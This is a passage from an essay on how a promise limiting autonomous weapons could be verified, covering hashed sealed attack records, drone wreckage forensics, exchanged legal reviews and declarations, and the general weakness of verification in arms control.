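Altmann would check attacks after they happen, using a method he and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013. For each attack by a remotely operated weapon, the army would store the video the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon would keep its own record of when it fired.

Software would then calculate a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code, so the army could give the codes to an international organisation without revealing anything useful to an enemy. Months later, the organisation would choose some attacks, at random or because it suspected a violation, and ask for the original records. If those records produced the same codes, the organisation would know that nobody had changed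 them since the attack.

The method is cheap, because armies already record most remotely controlled attacks, and it reveals little during the fighting. But a matching code proves only that a record is unchanged, not that it was genuine to begin with. A video of someone's hands does not show whether the person considered the target or approved it by reflex. An army could also leave an attack out of the system, and the organisation would then have to learn of it from witnesses or wreckage. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

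A drone that destroys itself in an attack would have to send its record to the control station beforehand, which it cannot do once jamming has cut the link. If the promise allowed drones to finish an attack under jamming, those attacks would be the hardest to verify.

Altmann designed the method for a strict ban, under which a person would control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, apart from some close-range defences. A promise that allowed autonomous attacks within limits would need a different record. The army could seal a record of the area, time and targets that the user entered before launch. Jamming would not affect it, and investigators could later compare it with where the weapon struck.

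### Evidence from the battlefield

Investigators can also look for evidence of autonomy in drone wreckage, which doesn't require an army's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that wreckage is plentiful because Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose them in great numbers. An inability to receive remote commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. The absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that it did not, but the presence of one is only weak evidence that it did.

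The speed and scale of an attack are further clues. If 100 munitions each attack a different target within one minute, and the army has only five operators, they cannot have spent 30 seconds reviewing each attack. Altmann suggests looking for swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators. But Kallenborn warns that drones following routes programmed in advance can look much the same, and investigators may not know how many operators an army had.

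Military drones are harder to examine than commercial ones, because their software may be encrypted and investigators rarely have an intact example for comparison. They may also destroy themselves. This puts two aims of the promise in conflict, because self-destruction limits how long a drone stays dangerous but also removes the evidence of how it behaved. A device that disarms the drone and leaves it intact would be better for verification, but armies that do not want the enemy to get their technology will resist it.

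All these methods detect use. They reveal little about whether a government is developing a forbidden weapon that it has not yet used.

### Exchanged legal reviews and declarations

Governments could exchange their legal reviews so that each had some view of the weapons others were developing. Heyns recommended transparency about these reviews in 2013, and the December 2025 draft of the rolling text encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily. A full review would show what the lawyers asked, how many trials the weapon passed and under what conditions the lawyers approved it. An enemy who read it would also learn how to defeat the weapon, for example by waiting until its timer runs out.

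A summary of the review would be safer to share. It could state that the weapon has a means of deactivation and cannot change its own targeting software while in service, and give the number of trials without describing their conditions. Other governments could not verify these statements, but they could see which questions the reviewers had failed to ask.

Declarations disclose less but are easier to collect from every government. Altmann suggests that states declare their types of remotely controlled weapon, with photographs and sizes, as European states have done for tanks. He also suggests sending observers to military exercises and inspecting bases. Journalists and campaigners can also compare weapon wreckage with the declarations. ICRAC cites the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, run by non-governmental organisations, as a respected verifier in practice, even though no treaty gave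 it that role.

Sealed records are the best of these methods for checking how an army uses its weapons, as long as other evidence reveals any attacks the army omits from them. To check development, outsiders would have to rely on reviews and declarations that each government writes about itself, so the promise not to develop uncontrollable weapons is harder to verify than the promise not to use them.

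### A promise that nobody can verify

Weak verification is common in arms control. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight. Others only let the parties consult one another or report on themselves. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier success to a rare combination of mutual trust and mutual vulnerability.

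They also warn that without verification, honest governments could give up useful autonomous weapons while others merely claim to have done so. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states still assess their own compliance because major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001.

How much this matters depends on which weapons the promise covers. By Nitze's standard, a promise limited to weapons no army has a use for needs little verification, but one that also covers fast, jam-proof drones needs much more. A government could keep a second version of its software in storage and install it across its fleet when war begins. Its rival might find out about the software only from the first attacks, and if the rival had kept its own promise not to develop such software, it would have nothing to install in response.

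Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, argues that a treaty would help even if some main producers stayed out, because other governments could judge their behaviour against a clear rule. She adds that states are more likely to escalate a crisis by accident if they do not know how a rival operates its fast weapons. Wan and colleagues believe the Convention on Cluster Munitions has damaged the reputations of states that use those weapons, although it did not stop Russia or Ukraine from using them. Reputational pressure requires evidence of a violation, which is much easier to find for cluster munitions than for software.

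An unverified promise can also change how a government treats its own weapons. If a ministry has to write stop rules, count trials and keep records of attacks, its auditors and its parliament can ask to see them. An engineer who knows a project has broken the rule can point to a document. This works best in countries where auditors are independent and engineers can complain safely. It does little to reassure a rival about countries without those protections.

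Some of the duties are worth accepting even if no other government accepts them. Thorough trials, trained crews and honest investigations protect an army's own pilots, as the Patriot shootings showed, so a government that adopts them loses little if its rivals don't. It loses more if its drones stand down when jammed while a rival secretly builds drones that don't. Governments could reasonably accept most of the promise on trust, but they are unlikely to accept the requirement to stand down under jamming without sealed records or some other way to check that rivals are complying.
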